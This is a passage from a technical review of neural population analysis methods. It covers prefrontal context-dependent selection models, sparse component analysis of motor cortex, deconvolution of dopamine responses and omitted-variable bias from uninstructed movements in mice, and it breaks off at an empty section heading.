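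The six motion strengths and six colour strengths gave 36 displays, each shown in both contexts. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues specified the context of each average response and which displays shared an input because they had the same motion or colour strength. They also required the inputs to follow the same time course for all strengths favouring the same target. They did not supply the numerical strengths, the shape of the time courses, the directions of the inputs or a label for the choice. The fit inferred all of these, with a penalty on large inputs so that the inputs could not reproduce the recorded activity by themselves.

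To choose the number of dimensions, they left out one display at a time and predicted the responses to it. This works because the motion and colour strengths of the missing display also occur in other displays, so the model can combine inputs it has already estimated. The best models had 13 to 18 latent dimensions, well above the four variables that describe the task, and three dimensions for each input. Models with one-dimensional inputs did clearly worse.

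Most of the input variance lay in a plane. One direction in this plane followed the signed strength of the stimulus and another followed its absolute strength, so inputs of increasing strength traced a curve. Aoi and colleagues had added absolute strength to their regression by hand. It also appeared in this fit, which used no numerical labels, and that is good evidence that it belongs in the description.

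The best model explained 27% of the variance. That sounds low, but the responses were unsmoothed, and every unit counted equally, including those that fired less than once per second. To find out whether the linear rule was holding the fit back, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues compared it with a more flexible model, tensor factor regression, which drops the rule. Leaving out the starting state, it has the form

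$$x(t) = \sum_{t'} M_{t-t'}\,u(t')$$

where $M_k$ describes the effect of an input after a delay of $k$ steps and can be any matrix. The dynamical model is the special case in which $M_k = A^kB$ for $k \ge 0$ and $M_k = 0$ for negative delays. The extra freedom brought little or no improvement, so linear dynamics seem adequate within each context. Both models assume that the effects of motion and colour add, however, so the comparison doesn't show that the unexplained 73% is noise.

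### Two mechanisms with the same trajectories

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted several versions of the dynamical model. In one, the circuit's own dynamics $A$ changed between contexts and the input directions stayed fixed, as in the trained network of the 2013 study. In another, the dynamics stayed fixed and the inputs changed in direction and strength. Both fitted the recordings about equally well, and allowing both changes at once did not improve the fit. A version that allowed neither change fitted much worse, even though its starting state could differ between contexts. In a linear system, a different starting state shifts all the responses in a context by the same amount, so it cannot turn off the effect of one stimulus.

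Both successful versions also reproduced the paths in the TDR subspace. A small example shows how this can happen. Let the first dimension be the choice axis, the second the motion axis, and the third a direction that the TDR plot leaves out. When a brief motion pulse $u$ arrives, the selection vector $\lambda$ determines how far the pulse finally moves the activity along the choice axis, as in the trained network. Everything else shrinks by a factor $a$ at each step, where $0 < a < 1$.

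| Case | Pulse $u$ | Selection vector $\lambda$ | Activity after $t$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion relevant, either mechanism | $(0,1,1)$ | $(1,0,1)$ | $(1-a^t,\; a^t,\; a^t)$ |
| Motion irrelevant, dynamics change | $(0,1,1)$ | $(1,0,0)$ | $(0,\; a^t,\; a^t)$ |
| Motion irrelevant, input changes | $(0,1,0)$ | $(1,0,1)$ | $(0,\; a^t,\; 0)$ |

The last two rows have the same first two coordinates at every step, so the two mechanisms give identical plots. In both, the irrelevant pulse appears on the motion axis at full strength and never moves the activity along the choice axis. In the last row, the input changes between contexts, but only along the third dimension.

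Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, demonstrated the problem in networks whose mechanism they could inspect. They write the difference between contexts in an input's effect on the choice as

$$\Delta(u\cdot\lambda) = \Delta u\cdot\bar\lambda + \bar u\cdot\Delta\lambda$$

where $\Delta$ is the relevant context minus the irrelevant one and a bar is the average of the two. The first term comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the selection vector. Networks whose recurrent connections form a matrix of rank one can use only the first. Zhang and colleagues trained such networks on a version of the task, and TDR still showed a clear response to the irrelevant input. The 2013 simulations of rival explanations had not covered this possibility, because all of those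 explanations measured an input's effect by its overlap with the choice axis.

In the three-dimensional example, recording the missing dimension would settle the question. But in the prefrontal recordings, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted the responses of all the units and still could not tell the mechanisms apart, because nobody had measured the inputs to the prefrontal cortex. Without those measurements, the same activity can be explained either by a new input or by the circuit's continuing response to an earlier one.

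Their control analysis supports the same conclusion. They fitted both versions to the activity of a trained network whose inputs, by design, did not change with context. The version with the wrong mechanism fitted as well as the other, but it needed a very large number of latent dimensions and extreme amplification of some activity patterns, which might have revealed the error. Neither version showed these signs when fitted to the monkeys' activity.

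The input mechanism requires modest changes. In monkey A, the irrelevant motion input was on average 38% weaker than the relevant one, and the irrelevant colour input was 22% weaker. The main motion direction turned by about 33 degrees and the main colour direction by about 25 degrees. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues note that attention changes activity in sensory areas by similar amounts in some experiments. Changes of this size are far from the complete filtering of irrelevant stimuli that early selection proposes, but they reopen the possibility that part of the selection happens before the signals reach prefrontal cortex.

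### Axes that affect behaviour

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, object to TDR for a different reason. Activity along an axis can correlate with motion without having any influence on the animal's choice. They propose to look for axes whose activities interact as the nodes of a small circuit that performs the task:

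$$y = Qx, \qquad \dot x = -x + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{rec}}x + w_{\text{in}}u), \qquad z = w_{\text{out}}x$$

Each node in $x$ corresponds to one axis in population activity, given by a column of $Q$, and the columns are perpendicular. The matrix $w_{\text{rec}}$ contains the connections between nodes, $u$ the task inputs and $z$ the choice. The model has eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The fit must match both the recorded activity and the correct behaviour. In this respect the latent circuit model assumes more than TDR, because it uses the same kinds of labels and adds a hypothesis about how the variables interact.

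Langdon and Engel first tested it on artificial networks of 50 units trained on the task. In the inferred circuit, the node for the motion context inhibited the colour nodes, and the node for the colour context inhibited the motion nodes. The fit used only the network's activity, so the true connections $W_{\text{rec}}$ provided an independent check. When projected onto the inferred axes as $Q^\top W_{\text{rec}}Q$, these connections matched those of the inferred circuit with a correlation of 0.89.

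Each connection between two nodes of the small circuit corresponds to a specific pattern of connections in the full network, which can be altered to test the circuit. When Langdon and Engel weakened the pattern corresponding to inhibition of colour in the motion context, colour began to influence the network's choices on motion trials, as expected from the small circuit. They found inhibition of irrelevant inputs in all 200 networks they trained. They also found the 2013 study's selection vector mechanism in their networks, and interpret it as a local linear description of the same inhibition.

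In the monkeys, signals for motion and colour along the latent circuit axes were much weaker when irrelevant than when relevant. These axes accounted for 11% of the variance in monkey A and 7% in monkey F. When Langdon and Engel set the connections between nodes to zero and fitted the model again, they obtained different axes, along which the irrelevant signals were less suppressed, as in the earlier regression analyses. Both kinds of axis exist in the same recordings, so a result along one does not rule out a different result along the other.

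The inhibition could arise because a circuit with so few nodes may have few ways to solve the task. To check this, Langdon and Engel shuffled the neural responses across conditions while leaving the task intact. Fits to the shuffled responses gave more varied connections than fits to the real ones, so the recordings influence the inferred circuit. But this test alone doesn't show that they are the source of the inhibition.

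Langdon and Engel tested which axes matter for behaviour by stimulating a trained network along the motion axis from the latent circuit and along the axis of a linear decoder trained to predict motion strength. On the decoder axis, the irrelevant motion signal looked as strong as the relevant one. Stimulation along the latent circuit axis shifted the network's choices on motion trials, while stimulation of the same size along the decoder axis had little effect.

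This is convincing evidence that a variable can be easy to decode along an axis that hardly affects behaviour, but it is weaker evidence against TDR, because a decoder axis and a TDR axis can differ. Suppose motion affects only neuron 1, but neurons 1 and 2 share the same noise. The best decoder subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 to cancel the noise, which gives the weights $(1,-1)$. Regressing activity on motion, as TDR does, gives $(1,0)$, the change that motion causes. Pushing the activity along $(1,-1)$ doesn't reproduce the effect of a motion stimulus, so the fact that it doesn't change the choice tells us little about the regression axis.

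Langdon and Engel could not stimulate the monkeys' brains, so they examined errors on trials where motion and colour favoured different targets. If suppression of the irrelevant signal supports the correct choice, it should be weaker when the monkey errs, and it was weaker in both contexts and both monkeys. This links the latent circuit axes to behaviour, but only by correlation. Something else that differs between correct and error trials, such as attention, could contribute to the correlation.

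### What is settled about these recordings

The case against a single fixed axis is strong because model-based TDR and the dynamical model make different assumptions, yet both need several dimensions for the stimulus. Irrelevant motion still appears in prefrontal cortex, as in the 2013 study, but how much weaker it is than relevant motion depends on the axes used to measure it. The signal Aoi and colleagues decoded in monkey A was only slightly weaker for irrelevant stimuli than for relevant ones, whereas the latent circuit axes show strong suppression.

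Aoi and colleagues found no obvious rotation in monkey F's colour signal and decoded colour less accurately than in monkey A. They suggest that monkey F found colour harder to judge, which would fit its behaviour. Its colour signal was weak or absent in the dynamical models too, so conclusions about colour rest mostly on monkey A.

The analyses also differ on when activity rotates. Aoi and colleagues found that it rotates after the initial straight movement. In the dynamical models, choice signals first appear in patterns that rotate and decay quickly, then settle into slower ones with little or no rotation. The two studies found similar choice axes, with their first axes 35 degrees apart and their second axes 22 degrees apart, so they differ mainly on how activity moves from one axis to the other.

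Averaging the same data further is unlikely to identify the selection mechanism. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues note that trial-by-trial fluctuations can sometimes separate inputs from a circuit's own dynamics, but this requires recording many units at once, and here only a few were recorded together. Stimulation may be a better test. In their simulations, pushing prefrontal activity along several of its high-variance directions produced a disturbance that grew before it decayed if the dynamics changed with context, and one that decayed without growing if the inputs changed instead. Briefly removing the motion or colour signal from the display produced much subtler differences, which an experiment might not detect.

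## Motor cortex decomposed without labels

All the analyses of the colour-and-motion recordings relied on knowing which stimulus appeared, which context applied and what the correct answer was. In motor cortex, it is less obvious which variables to include. An experimenter can set the target of a reach, but has to infer when the animal is preparing the reach, executing it and holding its arm still afterwards. Most neurons in motor cortex fire both while a monkey waits to move and while it moves, with no clear relation between the two responses.

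Earlier studies separated preparation from execution by cutting each trial into periods and analyzing each one separately. This works if researchers already suspect the division and know roughly when it occurs. *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity* (Zimnik, An and colleagues, 2026) introduced sparse component analysis (SCA), which looks for such divisions using the activity alone. SCA assumes that different computations are not always active at the same time and that they use nearly perpendicular axes.

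### Three terms

SCA minimizes

$$\lVert W(X - XUV)\rVert_F^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\lVert XU\rVert_1 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{orth}}\lVert VV^\top - I\rVert_F^2$$

over $U$ and $V$, leaving out constant offsets. $X$ is again the data matrix. The columns of $U$ turn firing rates into factors, $Z = XU$, and the rows of $V$ hold the loadings. The subscript $F$ with the square means the sum of all squared entries, and the subscript 1 means the sum of all absolute values.

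The first term is the reconstruction error. $W$ is a diagonal matrix that weights each time point, with larger weights when the population is less active. Motor cortex is much more active during movement than before it, so an unweighted fit could have a low total error even if it reconstructed preparatory activity poorly.

The second term penalizes factor activity, which favors factors that are quiet at many time points. It does not push the loadings toward zero, so a factor can still involve every neuron. Each row of $V$ must have length one, like the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, because otherwise shrinking the factors and scaling up $V$ would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

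The third term keeps the loadings nearly perpendicular. Since the rows of $V$ have length one, the off-diagonal entries of $VV^\top$ are the cosines of the angles between them, and the penalty is the sum of their squares. Two loading vectors at 60 degrees add $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$ to the penalty. Zimnik and colleagues also tried forcing the loadings to be exactly perpendicular. The results were usually very similar, but in one monkey the strict version separated posture from preparation less well.

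By default, $\lambda_{\text{sparse}}$ makes the sparsity term 10% of the reconstruction error at the start of the fit. For the cycling and worm data, Zimnik and colleagues raised it to about ten times the default, near the point where reconstruction begins to worsen.

### The two-factor example

Because of the rotation problem, only the second term distinguishes the true axes from a mixture of them. Suppose two true factors are active at separate times. While the first is active, the state is $(1, 0)$, and its absolute values sum to 1. After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the same state has coordinates of size 0.71 and 0.71, which sum to about 1.41. The same happens while the second factor is active, so the penalty is lowest on the true axes.

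The squares sum to 1 in both cases, so a criterion based on variance does not distinguish them. PCA can even select the mixture if that puts more variance in the first component.

The argument breaks down when the factors are active together for too long. Let each factor have size 1 for 100 milliseconds, and let the two overlap for $\tau$ milliseconds. On the true axes, the absolute values add up to 200 whatever the overlap. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the state $(1, 1)$ during the overlap becomes $(1.41, 0)$, which now costs 1.41 rather than 2. Only one factor is active for the remaining $2(100-\tau)$ milliseconds, which also cost 1.41 each. The total is

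$$\sqrt{2}\,\big(2(100-\tau) + \tau\big) = \sqrt{2}\,(200 - \tau)$$

For $\tau = 50$ this is 212, so the true axes do better. For $\tau = 80$ it is 170, and the mixture does better. The two are equal at $\tau = 200 - 200/\sqrt{2} \approx 58.6$, which agrees with the limit of about 58% that Zimnik and colleagues report. No angle between 0 and 45 degrees does better than both 0 and 45 degrees.

Above the limit, SCA returns one factor for what the two processes share and one for their difference. If the second process starts later, the common factor is active throughout. The difference factor is positive at the start, zero during the overlap and negative at the end. A reader could easily mistake this factor for a signal that marks the beginning and end of a movement.

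Zimnik and colleagues consider the limit acceptable because it is unclear whether two processes that are nearly always active together should count as two. This is reasonable as a definition, but it means that the experiment has to include times or conditions in which one process runs without the other. Adjusting the penalties cannot make up for their absence.

### Reaching

The most thorough test used recordings from two monkeys, with 124 units from monkey B and 130 from monkey A. Each monkey held its hand at a central point, saw one of eight targets, waited for a go cue, reached, and held the target for 600 milliseconds. After its reward, it moved back to the centre whenever it chose. Zimnik and colleagues averaged the trials for each direction and subtracted the mean over directions at every moment, leaving only activity that depended on direction. They then decomposed this activity into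 eight factors.

In monkey B, two factors became active shortly after the target appeared, stayed active through the delay and dropped sharply just before the reach. Three were active for about the duration of the reach, and two stayed active while the monkey held the target. The last was active only before the return reach. For every factor, a single period (preparation, execution or posture) accounted for more than 60% of its variance across directions. Results in monkey A were similar. The principal components, by contrast, were often active through most of the trial, as single neurons were.

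No cue imposed a delay before the return reaches. One of the two preparatory factors from the outward reach became active again, but only briefly. The execution factors then repeated with their signs reversed, and the posture factors returned to about where they had started. This suggests that the long plateau in standard delay tasks is unusual and reflects a monkey staying ready for a cue it can't predict.

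Sparsity barely reduced the fit. SCA and PCA with the same time weights captured virtually the same variance and predicted the activity of held-out neurons in held-out directions equally well. The two methods therefore found nearly the same subspace but used different axes to describe it.

### How labels can limit discovery

Zimnik and colleagues compared these factors with those from a supervised method, which was given the boundaries of all three kinds of period and found a separate subspace for each. They reconstructed each SCA factor from the supervised factors for only one kind of period. The average $R^2$ was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for the weighted principal components and 0.72 for randomly rotated ones. The differences between these values matter more than the values themselves, because even random rotations reach 0.72.

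They then labeled only two kinds of period for the supervised method, preparation and everything from movement onward. An experimenter could easily have made this choice before posture-related activity was known. Because the labels covered only two processes, the method could not separate out a third, and the resulting factors mixed movement with posture and did worse than SCA.

Demixed PCA was given labels for reach direction and time. It found factors that depended strongly on direction but mixed preparation, execution and posture. All three depend on direction, so a direction label cannot separate them. TDR would have the same problem, because it would take its single "direction" axis from whichever process was strongest. Model-based TDR could capture all three processes, but it would then need an unsupervised criterion to choose axes among them, as it did in prefrontal cortex.

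Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) faced a related problem in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*. They first compared subspaces that they had assigned to different kinds of force production. This comparison required an informed guess about which skill was relevant when, and it did not show how the factors themselves developed over time, so they turned to SCA.

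However, labels do no harm when they are complete. On the reaching data, the supervised method with correct periods is the standard against which SCA scores 0.93. Researchers had also identified posture-related activity by other means before this analysis. The analysis with SCA showed that posture factors follow the hand across voluntary reaches, and that they can be found without labels.

### Cycling with one arm and with two

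Cycling was more likely to reveal something new, since the stages of a movement lasting several seconds were not established. Monkeys C and D turned a hand pedal to move along a virtual track. The 20 conditions combined five distances (from half a cycle to seven cycles), two directions, and two starting positions (the top or bottom of the cycle). The data came from 116 and 117 neurons, and Zimnik and colleagues requested 40 factors.

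Some factors again corresponded to preparation, execution or posture. The preparatory factors depended on starting position and pedalling direction but hardly on distance beyond one cycle. The execution factors were rhythmic and active throughout cycling, and the posture factors were active between movements.

Another group of factors was active for roughly the last 500 milliseconds before the monkey stopped. These stopping factors depended on the pedalling direction and on where the pedal would come to rest. One was active only when forward cycling ended at the bottom, whether the monkey had pedalled seven or four cycles from a bottom start or half a cycle from a top start. Its activity therefore depended on how the movement ended rather than on how it began or how long it was.

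Previous work on this task had not described these factors. They may reflect preparation to stop, the commands for stopping, or both. Zimnik and colleagues suggest that an experiment could separate the two by announcing the stopping position before an unpredictable stop signal. Activity tied to the end of an action also appears in grasping. *Using transient, effector-specific neural responses to gate decoding for brain–computer interfaces* describes components for the onset and offset of a grasp in human motor cortex. Finding them involved first aligning the recordings to those two events, whereas SCA found its factors without alignment to the stop.

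Each preparatory factor in the cycling data accounts for only 1 to 2% of the variance that the method explains, so the denoising step of TDR could remove it. The factor accounts for much more of the variance during the short time it is active.

Seven-cycle and four-cycle movements used the same factors at corresponding moments, but the four-cycle movements had a shorter stretch of steady execution in the middle. Even half-cycle movements mostly used the same factors.

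In the two-handed task, monkeys E and F cycled with the left arm, the right arm or both, while electrodes recorded from both hemispheres (586 units in E and 738 in F). Most neurons fired during movements of either arm, but SCA with 50 factors separated the arms almost completely. Factors that were active when the left arm moved alone were nearly inactive when the right arm moved alone, and vice versa. During two-handed cycling, both sets were active at slightly reduced strength, along with a few factors that were active only in that condition. An analysis that assumed two-handed movement was the sum of its one-handed parts could not have represented those additional factors.

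Zimnik and colleagues also applied SCA to one recording from each of eight male *C. elegans* worms during mating, with 49 to 54 identified neurons per recording. The average correlation between a factor and its best-matching behaviour was 0.47, compared with 0.37 for PCA. In an artificial recurrent network of 128 units trained on fifteen tasks, SCA found separate factors for the relevant stimulus, the decision and the timing of the output, which the network reused across tasks.

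### Other criteria on the same data

To compare methods on data with known factors, Zimnik and colleagues simulated 50 neurons driven by two factors. In one simulation, the first factor always started before the second, and their durations and overlap varied. In the other, the two factors were active either alone or together, like the left and right arms. SCA recovered the true factors in both simulations. PCA mixed them, and neither ICA nor non-negative matrix factorization recovered them consistently, even though the latter was tested on a version of the simulation with positive loadings to suit it.

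These simulations favour SCA because the true factors had perpendicular loadings and did not fully overlap. The methods' results were closer on the reaching data. Zimnik and colleagues computed the share of each factor's variance that fell in preparation, execution and posture, and added up the differences between the three shares. The sum is 2 if a factor is active in only one period and 0 if the shares are equal. For this comparison they kept the activity common to all directions, since non-negative factorization cannot use mean-subtracted rates.

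| Method | Separation of periods | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SCA | 1.30 | Needs factors that don't overlap too much |
| Non-negative factorization | 1.30 | Cannot represent a factor that goes both up and down, so it captures much less variance |
| PCA followed by varimax | 1.12 | Less consistent on the simulations |
| ICA | 1.05 | Splits factors when asked for too many |

Varimax rotates the factors so that their activity is more uneven at each time point, and therefore sparser. Ordinary PCA did not separate the periods at all. Every method that did separate them favours sparse factors, directly or as a side effect, so sparsity seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. Zimnik and colleagues include PCA with varimax in their software as a fast approximation to SCA.

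They also built a nonlinear version, a sparse autoencoder with an added penalty for overlapping weights. On the cycling data, it needed 10 factors to explain more than 70% of the variance in held-out data, while linear SCA needed 40. It also found the same four categories. Sparse autoencoders for language models can't use the orthogonality penalty in this way, because their dictionaries have more directions than dimensions.

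### Could SCA have invented these factors?

Zimnik and colleagues think a method that rewards sparse factors is unlikely to produce them from activity that has no sparse structure. Each factor is a weighted sum of recorded firing rates, and together the factors have to reconstruct those rates. If the activity has no natural sparse description, making the factors sparser should raise the reconstruction error by more than it lowers the sparsity penalty.

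This protects against factors that misrepresent the activity, but not against a misleading choice of axes. Rotating factors with perpendicular loadings changes neither the reconstruction error nor the orthogonality penalty. SCA returns the sparsest of these rotations, whether or not the circuit treats its axes as separate. In the example with 80% overlap, the fit is perfect and the loadings are perpendicular, but neither factor is one of the true ones.

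The empirical checks are more persuasive. Preparatory activity stays fairly constant during the delay, so SCA should not find separate "early" and "late" preparatory factors. When Zimnik and colleagues ran SCA on the delay alone, its factors were no more concentrated in one part of the delay than those of weighted PCA. In the cycling data, SCA did not produce a separate execution factor for each middle cycle or each starting position, though it could have. It also recovered true oscillations from an artificial network, though it could have split them into a sequence of brief events.

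The alignment index provides a further check that does not involve sparsity. It is 1 when two sets of activity occupy the same subspace and near 0 when they share almost nothing. The index was 0.1 for preparation and the outward reach, where SCA found separate factors, and 0.85 for cycling from the top and from the bottom, where SCA found shared factors. This agreement is good evidence for the broad categories. It can't confirm individual factors within a category, because the index compares whole subspaces and stays the same when the axes inside them rotate.

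At this finer level, the results depend on the number of factors, the orthogonality penalty and the number of neurons. With eight factors, outward and return reaches shared their execution factors. With 24, they shared only some, which fits an alignment index of 0.43. When Zimnik and colleagues removed the orthogonality penalty, 24 factors split the two reaches almost entirely, which is wrong given the same index. They never saw such splitting with the default penalty. Too few neurons cause the opposite error. In a sample of 20 neurons, some factors were active during both preparation and movement.

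Knowledge of the task also entered before and after the fit. The reaching data were averaged across trials aligned to target onset and to the start of each reach, so task events had already organized the data, although SCA did not receive the boundaries. The fit returned unnamed factors in no meaningful order. Zimnik and colleagues sorted them by when they were most active, and in the cycling data grouped them by hand according to their supposed roles. The terms "preparation" and "stopping" therefore come from people who knew what the monkey was doing. Zimnik and colleagues themselves caution that a factor active before a stop need not reflect preparation for it.

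### Known event times, unknown responses

Some methods use labels for part of the problem only. In deconvolutional unrolled neural learning (DUNL), from Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, the researcher can supply the times of events and leave the method to find what response each event produces and how strong it is on each occasion. The model for the activity of one neuron on one trial is

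$$\mu(t) = g\Big(a + \sum_k \sum_s h_k(s)\,x_k(t-s)\Big)$$

where $a$ is the baseline and $g$ a fixed function that suits the type of recording, such as spike counts. The kernel $h_k$ is the time course of a response. The code $x_k$ is zero except at events, where its value gives the size of the response. Each event thus adds a scaled copy of the kernel to the activity. "Unrolled" refers to the fitting procedure, in which the steps of an algorithm that estimates the codes become the layers of a neural network whose weights are the kernels.

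If either the kernels or the sizes were known, finding the other would be a regression. DUNL estimates both, so it is a factorization with the event times given.

Tolooshams and colleagues applied it to 40 dopamine neurons in mice. The mice received between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of reward, either without warning or 1.5 seconds after an odour that predicted the reward's timing but not its size. Other researchers had proposed that these neurons respond to a reward twice in quick succession, first to its salience (that something noteworthy happened) and then to its value. Researchers usually count spikes in a single window after the reward, which blends the two responses.

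DUNL received the spikes, the times of the odour and the reward, and the number of kernels (one for the odour and two for the reward), but not the reward sizes. One reward kernel had almost the same strength for all reward sizes, while the other's strength rose steeply with size. That kernel's strength tracked reward size better than the spike count in a 600-millisecond window did, clearly for unexpected rewards and marginally for expected ones ($p = 0.05$). Leaving out the first 125 to 150 milliseconds improved the spike count, but DUNL's estimate was still better.

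Because the sizes were withheld from the fit, their relation to the second kernel is a real test. Tolooshams and colleagues fit two reward kernels because the earlier proposal had two, so the result can't count as a discovery that there are two. Attaching two kernels to one event also brings back the rotation ambiguity, because different pairs of kernels can produce the same sums. Requiring the kernels to be non-negative rules out some pairs but does not always leave only one.

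DUNL can also be used without event times. In recordings from the thalamus of rats, Tolooshams and colleagues withheld the times of 16 whisker deflections per trial and let DUNL place up to 18 events, all with one shared kernel. It located the deflections better than an algorithm that detected peaks in the smoothed spike train, and the kernel resembled the whisker's velocity. They expect inferring event times to work best when the signal is strong relative to the noise. For weaker responses, such as those to brief odour pulses in the olfactory cortex of mice, they supplied the times.

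## Movements that were not on the list of task variables

The list of variables for TDR usually comes from the task design: stimulus, context, choice and reward. But a mouse waiting to report a decision also whisks, sniffs and shifts its hind legs. If neurons respond to these movements, a regression without movement variables either leaves that activity unexplained or attributes it to a listed variable.

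### Task and movement in one regression

In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) trained mice to report whether clicks or lights came from the left or the right. With its head held still, a mouse started each trial by touching a handle, received the stimulus twice, waited one second, and licked a spout on one side for water. Musall and colleagues measured activity across the upper surface of the cortex in 11 mice with widefield imaging, which pools the fluorescence of many neurons. They also imaged more than 13,000 single neurons in 10 mice with a two-photon microscope. Two cameras filmed the face and body.

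They then predicted activity on single trials from three groups of variables. The task group included the stimulus, the choice and the time within the trial. Instructed movements were those the task required, such as licking. Uninstructed movements were all other movements the sensors and cameras recorded, including whisking and movements of the nose and hind legs.

The video has too many pixels to use directly, so Musall and colleagues applied singular value decomposition and kept the 200 components with the most variance. They did the same for the changes between frames. The components became extra columns of $S$ in the regression model $X = SB + E$. The study therefore combines the two approaches, since it decomposes the behaviour without supervision and then regresses neural activity on the result.

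A lick is also visible on video, so the predictor columns overlap. Musall and colleagues used a QR decomposition to remove from the video components anything the other movement variables could explain, and then to remove from the uninstructed movements anything the instructed ones could explain. This step orthogonalizes the predictors, while TDR orthogonalizes coefficient vectors, but order matters in both. Here the order works against the uninstructed movements because any overlap is assigned to the instructed ones.

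The table gives two percentages of variance for each group, both measured on held-out data. "Alone" is the variance the group predicts by itself. "Unique" is the variance the full model no longer predicts when the group's values are shuffled in time.

| Variables | Widefield, alone | Widefield, unique | Neurons, alone | Neurons, unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 17.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| Instructed movements | 17.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 1.2 |
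| Uninstructed movements | 38.3 | 17.8 | 32.6 | 21.2 |
| Full model | 41.2 | – | 37.0 | – |

In the widefield data, task variables predict 17.6% of the variance, but movements can also predict 14.7 percentage points of that, leaving 2.9 that only task variables predict. A regression on task variables alone would attribute the full 17.6% to the task.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the movement group has hundreds of video components and the data include the period before the stimulus, when uninstructed movements made their largest unique contribution. However, uninstructed movements remained the most predictive group when Musall and colleagues left out the video and all other continuous signals. *Movement and Performance Explain Widespread Cortical Activity in a Visual Detection Task (2020)* reports a compatible result from another task, with movements among the largest factors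 in a model that explained 33–55% of widefield variance. Task signals that explain little variance may still be important, since a weak signal can control the animal's choice.

### Averaging does not remove the movements

Mice make many uninstructed movements at similar moments in every trial, so averaging over trials does not cancel them as it would if their timing were random. The task variables predicted the trial averages almost perfectly but most single-trial fluctuations poorly, while the uninstructed movements predicted both well. Good predictions of averages are therefore weak evidence that a list of task variables is complete.

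Training makes the effect of uninstructed movements on neural activity harder to notice. Musall and colleagues followed four mice over ten weeks and found that these movements became less frequent but more closely aligned with the task. This matters because most studies record from expert animals.

Musall and colleagues divided an average response among the three groups by fitting the full model and adding up each group's part of the prediction separately. In the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), which mice need for directed licking, average activity rose smoothly from the stimulus to the response, resembling the gradual build-up of a decision. The model divided this rise into a task-related component during the stimulus, one related to uninstructed movements during the delay, and one related to instructed movements from about 350 milliseconds before the response. Two single neurons had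 similar average responses, but the model attributed one mainly to the task and the other mainly to uninstructed movements.

### Face movements without a task

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, found movement-related activity in mice that were not performing a task. They imaged about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of six mice running freely on a floating ball, in darkness or in front of a grey screen. To separate shared signals from noise, they divided the neurons into two groups and looked for patterns of activity that occurred in both. They called the variance of these patterns "reliable variance" and focused on the first 128 components, the ones in Humphries's example.

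They applied PCA to the motion in a video of the face, then used the components to predict neural activity by reduced-rank regression, which limits the rank of the coefficient matrix, as model-based TDR does. Sixteen dimensions of facial movement predicted 21% of the total variance in the 128 neural components, or 31% of the reliable variance. Running speed, pupil size and whisking together predicted only 11% of the total, so using these three variables alone would have missed about half of what the video could predict. Adding them to the video improved the prediction by less than one percentage point.

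PCA on the neural activity also captured the influence of movement, but could not show that movement was the source. Running, whisking and pupil size accounted for about half the variance of the first neural component. Without those measurements, a researcher would have seen a large, slow fluctuation with no obvious meaning.

Stringer and colleagues also recorded with eight Neuropixels probes at once in each of three mice. These thin electrode arrays can reach several brain areas along their length. Facial movement predicted 21.9% of the total variance on average across areas and 35.7% in the thalamus. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Musall and colleagues, because Stringer and colleagues averaged activity over longer time steps and had no task variables that could explain some of the same variance as the video.

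When Stringer and colleagues showed the mice natural images, individual visual neurons carried information about both images and movement. But across the population, the subspaces for images and behaviour overlapped in only one dimension, along which most neurons became more or less active together. The behaviour subspace contained 11% of the image-related variance, and 96% of that lay in this one dimension. Visual cortex can therefore keep most information about an image separate from information about movement.

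### How a missing variable creates an effect

Separate axes in the brain do not protect a regression from a missing variable. Suppose a neuron's rate $r$, measured from its mean, depends on choice $c$ and movement $m$:

$$r = \beta_c c + \beta_m m + \varepsilon$$

The animal moves differently for the two choices, so

$$m = \delta c + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the average change in movement per unit of choice and $\eta$ is the part of the movement unrelated to choice. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

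$$r = (\beta_c + \beta_m\delta)\,c + (\beta_m\eta + \varepsilon)$$

If the noise $\varepsilon$ is also unrelated to choice, a regression on choice alone estimates $\beta_c + \beta_m\delta$, where $\beta_m\delta$ is the omitted-variable bias.

If choice has no effect on activity, movement has an effect of 2, and movement rises by 0.5 per unit of choice, a regression that omits movement estimates a choice effect of $0 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1$. More trials would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. The same bias would hide a true choice effect of $-1$, because the estimate would be zero. A slow drift in the recording that happens to correlate with a task variable can bias the estimate in the same way.

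The formula applies to each neuron, so the bias also tilts TDR axes. If choice affects two neurons by $(1, 0)$ and movement affects them by $(0, 2)$, the true axes are perpendicular. With $\delta = 0.5$, a regression on choice alone returns $(1, 0) + 0.5\,(0, 2) = (1, 1)$, which is 45 degrees from the true choice axis, so activity projected onto the estimated axis would partly reflect movement.

Including $m$ in the regression recovers the correct coefficients as long as the movement also varies among trials with the same choice, so that $\eta$ is not always zero.

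Imperfect measurement removes only part of the bias. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the variation in the measured movement, among trials with the same choice, that reflects real movement rather than measurement noise. If that noise is unrelated to everything else, the choice coefficient becomes

$$\beta_c + \beta_m\delta\,(1-\lambda)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the example still gives a false choice effect of 0.5. A choice signal that remains after correcting for movement could therefore be movement that the cameras measured badly.

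The correction can also remove too much. Suppose a neuron encodes the mouse's choice, and its firing rate determines how much the mouse whisks. Whisking then predicts the firing rate perfectly, so a regression that includes whisking will show no effect of choice. Musall and colleagues suggest that mice might use a sequence of movements during the delay to help them remember their choice. In that case, there may be no clear division between cognitive and movement-related activity.

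### Modelling the measured behaviour first

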